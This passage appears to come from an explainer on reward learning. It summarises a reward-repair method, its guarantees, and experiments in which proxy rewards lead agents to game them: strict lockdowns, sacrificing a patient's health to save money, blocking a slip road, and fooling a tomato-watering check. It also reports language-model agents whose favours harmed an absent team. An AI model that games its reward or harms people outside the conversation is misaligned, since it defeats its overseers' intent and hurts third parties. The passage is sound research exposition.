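Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if another round of repair leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy's true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. This is because people have already compared the two policies. If they had preferred the reference policy's trajectories, the repaired reward would rank those higher, and training would not have produced the same policy again. The proof assumes that people compare every possible pair of trajectories, never make a mistake, and judge each trajectory by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. It also assumes that the repaired reward matches all their answers and that training finds the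 best policy for that reward.

The guarantee concerns true return as a whole, so it does not establish separability. In the second version of the garden, the greedy controller raises total plant health while the vegetables die. An owner who cares only about the total will prefer this outcome, and the repair will not change the controller's behaviour.

A separate theorem covers a version of the method that sometimes compares other pairs of policies to learn more. If true return is a weighted sum of known features, this version's total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than about √T, so the average shortfall shrinks as the rounds continue. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not use this version in their experiments because it would have been impractical in large environments.

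They tested repair on four simulated tasks in which a plausible proxy leads to bad behaviour:

| Task | What the proxy gets wrong | What an agent trained on it does |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money |
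| Controlling cars on a motorway | Rewards average speed | Blocks the slip road so that others can't join |
| Watering tomatoes | Rewards tomatoes that look watered | Visits a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look wet |

The repaired rewards produced policies that outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. After two rounds, the method was ahead of the alternatives in every task except traffic. By the end, it had matched or beaten all of them, including learning a reward from scratch and training on the proxy while staying close to the reference policy. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the two extra terms, the results became less stable and true return was lower.

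These averages come from only three training runs per method. Training longer on the repaired insulin reward eventually made the patient's results worse, so a repair that works at one strength of optimisation can fail at a higher one.

A more important limitation is that the preferences came from a program that knew the true reward, not from people. The program made some random errors, so the guarantee about the reference policy does not strictly apply to the experiments. It also counted the political damage from lockdowns in every comparison, because that damage was part of the true reward. A person comparing two records of infections and economic output might never think of it. The experiments therefore show that the method can correct a proxy in the most favourable case, when the judge knows everything that matters.

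### Harm that nobody shows the rater

A reward learned from people's judgements isn't trained to penalise harm that they can't see. Suppose two drain-cleaning products leave the floor equally clean, but one corrodes the pipes. Raters who see only the floor will prefer each product half the time. Asking 10,000 raters instead of 100 would bring the two products' learned rewards closer to equal.

Harm to people outside the conversation is especially easy to miss. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied language-model agents doing favours for one another in tasks designed to include a harmful option, always with a safe alternative. Of the favours the agents completed, 43.7 per cent harmed an absent team. Someone who rates an agent by how well it helped with their own work may approve of such a favour, since the harm falls on somebody else.

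Hindsight simulation lets raters judge later outcomes, but only those the simulator includes. If a chatbot recommends drain cleaners and the simulation ends after a day, the corrosive product looks at least as good as the mild one, and better if it clears the drain faster. Simulating a year would help only if the simulator includes corrosion. Otherwise, the rater sees twelve months of clear drains and may be more confident in the wrong answer than a rater who saw no simulation.

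Errors in the simulator can also affect what the chatbot learns to recommend. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a certain brand never damages pipes, training will favour recommending that brand, even if the chatbot describes it honestly. Liang and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't gain by distorting predictions that don't depend on what it says, but those predictions can still be wrong.

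A designer can look for such errors by comparing what happened to a random sample of real customers with what the simulator predicted. For the drain cleaner, this would mean waiting at least nine months and asking customers about their pipes as well as their drains.
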